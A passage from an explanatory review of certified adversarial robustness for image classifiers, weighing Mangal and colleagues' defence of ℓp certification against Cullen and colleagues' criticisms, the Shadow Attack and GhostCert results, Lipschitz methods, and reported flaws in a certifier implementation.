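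Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker stays within ε, which excludes the move from −0.5. In the other two cases, the clean input has the same label as 1.2, so the attack has not changed the label. Their theorem uses "not an adversarial example" only in this sense. The input may still have been altered, and the label of the clean input may be wrong. Without a limit on the attacker, the move from −0.5 becomes possible and cannot be detected from the certificate, which is the case that the Shadow Attack and GhostCert produce.

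The disagreement is therefore partly about wording. Specialists who hear that an input is not an adversarial example understand this to mean "within ε, in this norm", but other people may conclude that the input is safe. Cullen and colleagues regard such misunderstanding of what certification can do as a security risk in itself, because the word "guaranteed" may lead people to drop other precautions. None of the attack experiments measured whether people do so.

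A certificate can still be evidence that a label is correct when nobody is attacking. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate at inputs where they are locally robust. An operator can check this by measuring the share of certified predictions on a test set that are correct. For the classifier that always answers "cat", the share is 10 per cent. A high share is a reason to trust certified labels on similar inputs, but an attacker who can leave the ε-ball can choose inputs whose certified labels are wrong.

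### Whether the guarantee is worth having

In a second theorem, Mangal and colleagues show that no attacker who stays within ε can push a classifier's accuracy below its certified robust accuracy on the same distribution of inputs. They assume that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that a change within ε never alters the true label.

Attackers and defenders continue to compete over changes larger than the certified budget. The smoothed ensemble resisted the Shadow Attack on about 60 per cent of images, but failed against GhostCert on nearly all images. A developer who wants protection against natural-looking changes of any size still has to test each defence against known attacks.

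Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the common criticisms that ℓp budgets are too weak, because real attackers need not respect them, and too strong, because they assume an attacker who can set every pixel at will. They answer that resisting small changes is a minimum requirement for any security-critical use, and that a model that cannot do so should not be trusted to resist larger changes. They also describe ℓp certification as the basis for other guarantees, such as those for rotation.

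These arguments are sound for transformations that a formula can describe. Mangal and colleagues also cite results in which ℓp robustness improved resistance to other kinds of change, but the Shadow Attack is strong evidence against relying on this effect. The attack makes smooth changes that a person would largely ignore. It defeated the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues almost every time, but was less successful against the smoothed ensemble and DensePure.

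Their most persuasive argument is that nobody can prove a much broader guarantee. A certificate against every change that preserves an image's meaning would need a formal definition of "means the same to a person", and none exists. A second network could judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker could fool both networks together, which would make the certificate false. So no certifier could rule out GhostCert in general. This argument answers the criticism that ℓp certification covers too little, but it also supports the critics' view that a certificate alone cannot secure a system.

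Certification does seem to force attackers to make larger changes to an image. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Brau and colleagues plotted, a change of length 0.07 was enough to alter the label of one image. The guided attack on smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers needed a median change of 0.83 at σ = 0.5. One image is a poor basis for comparison, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold difference. How much this helps depends on whether larger changes are harder to make or easier to notice, and GhostCert suggests that they can still look natural.

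On most of these points the two sides answer different questions. Mangal and colleagues conclude that research on ℓp certification is still worthwhile, while conceding that its practical impact is unclear. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certified models are not ready to serve as a security measure. They address their paper to researchers in the field and propose ways to make certification usable, so they do not want the work to stop.

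The two positions conflict more over using certificates in operation. Mangal and colleagues favour attaching a certificate to each prediction, whereas the 2024 paper treats radii as information to keep from attackers. An operator can satisfy both by using the radius internally to decide whether to return a label or send the input to a person. The conflict remains when the person who submits an input expects to see how reliable the answer is.

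The two sides also disagree about Lipschitz methods. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these methods have trouble scaling to larger and more complex models. Mangal and colleagues consider them the most promising route because they are fast enough to certify each input while the model is in use. LipNeXt has since scaled to two billion parameters, which answers the objection about size. But its accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images is 57 per cent, so the problem of complex data remains unsolved.

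### Proposals and flaws in certifier software

The 2025 position paper calls for clear criteria that practitioners can use to judge certification schemes, and for presenting certificates in line with what they can do. For an individual prediction, that means stating at least the norm and the radius, and making clear that the guarantee doesn't cover whether the label is correct or what was done to the input beforehand.

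Cullen and colleagues also want certification software to be secure. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) shows why, reporting three exploitable flaws in a certifier implementation by Leino and colleagues. Two were programming errors, which were reported to the developers, and the third was a weakness caused by rounding. One of the errors made the certifier miscalculate Lipschitz constants for models with small weights. An attacker who chose a model's starting weights could exploit this error to make the certifier certify points that were not robust, even after the model had been trained for robustness.

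The same error could deceive anyone who downloads a model, because running the flawed certifier themselves would appear to confirm a supplier's false claim of high robustness. The paper's remedy is a certifier whose code has been formally proven correct, which rules out all three flaws. Such a certifier would not stop the Shadow Attack or GhostCert, because it would still issue a true certificate for a wrong label.
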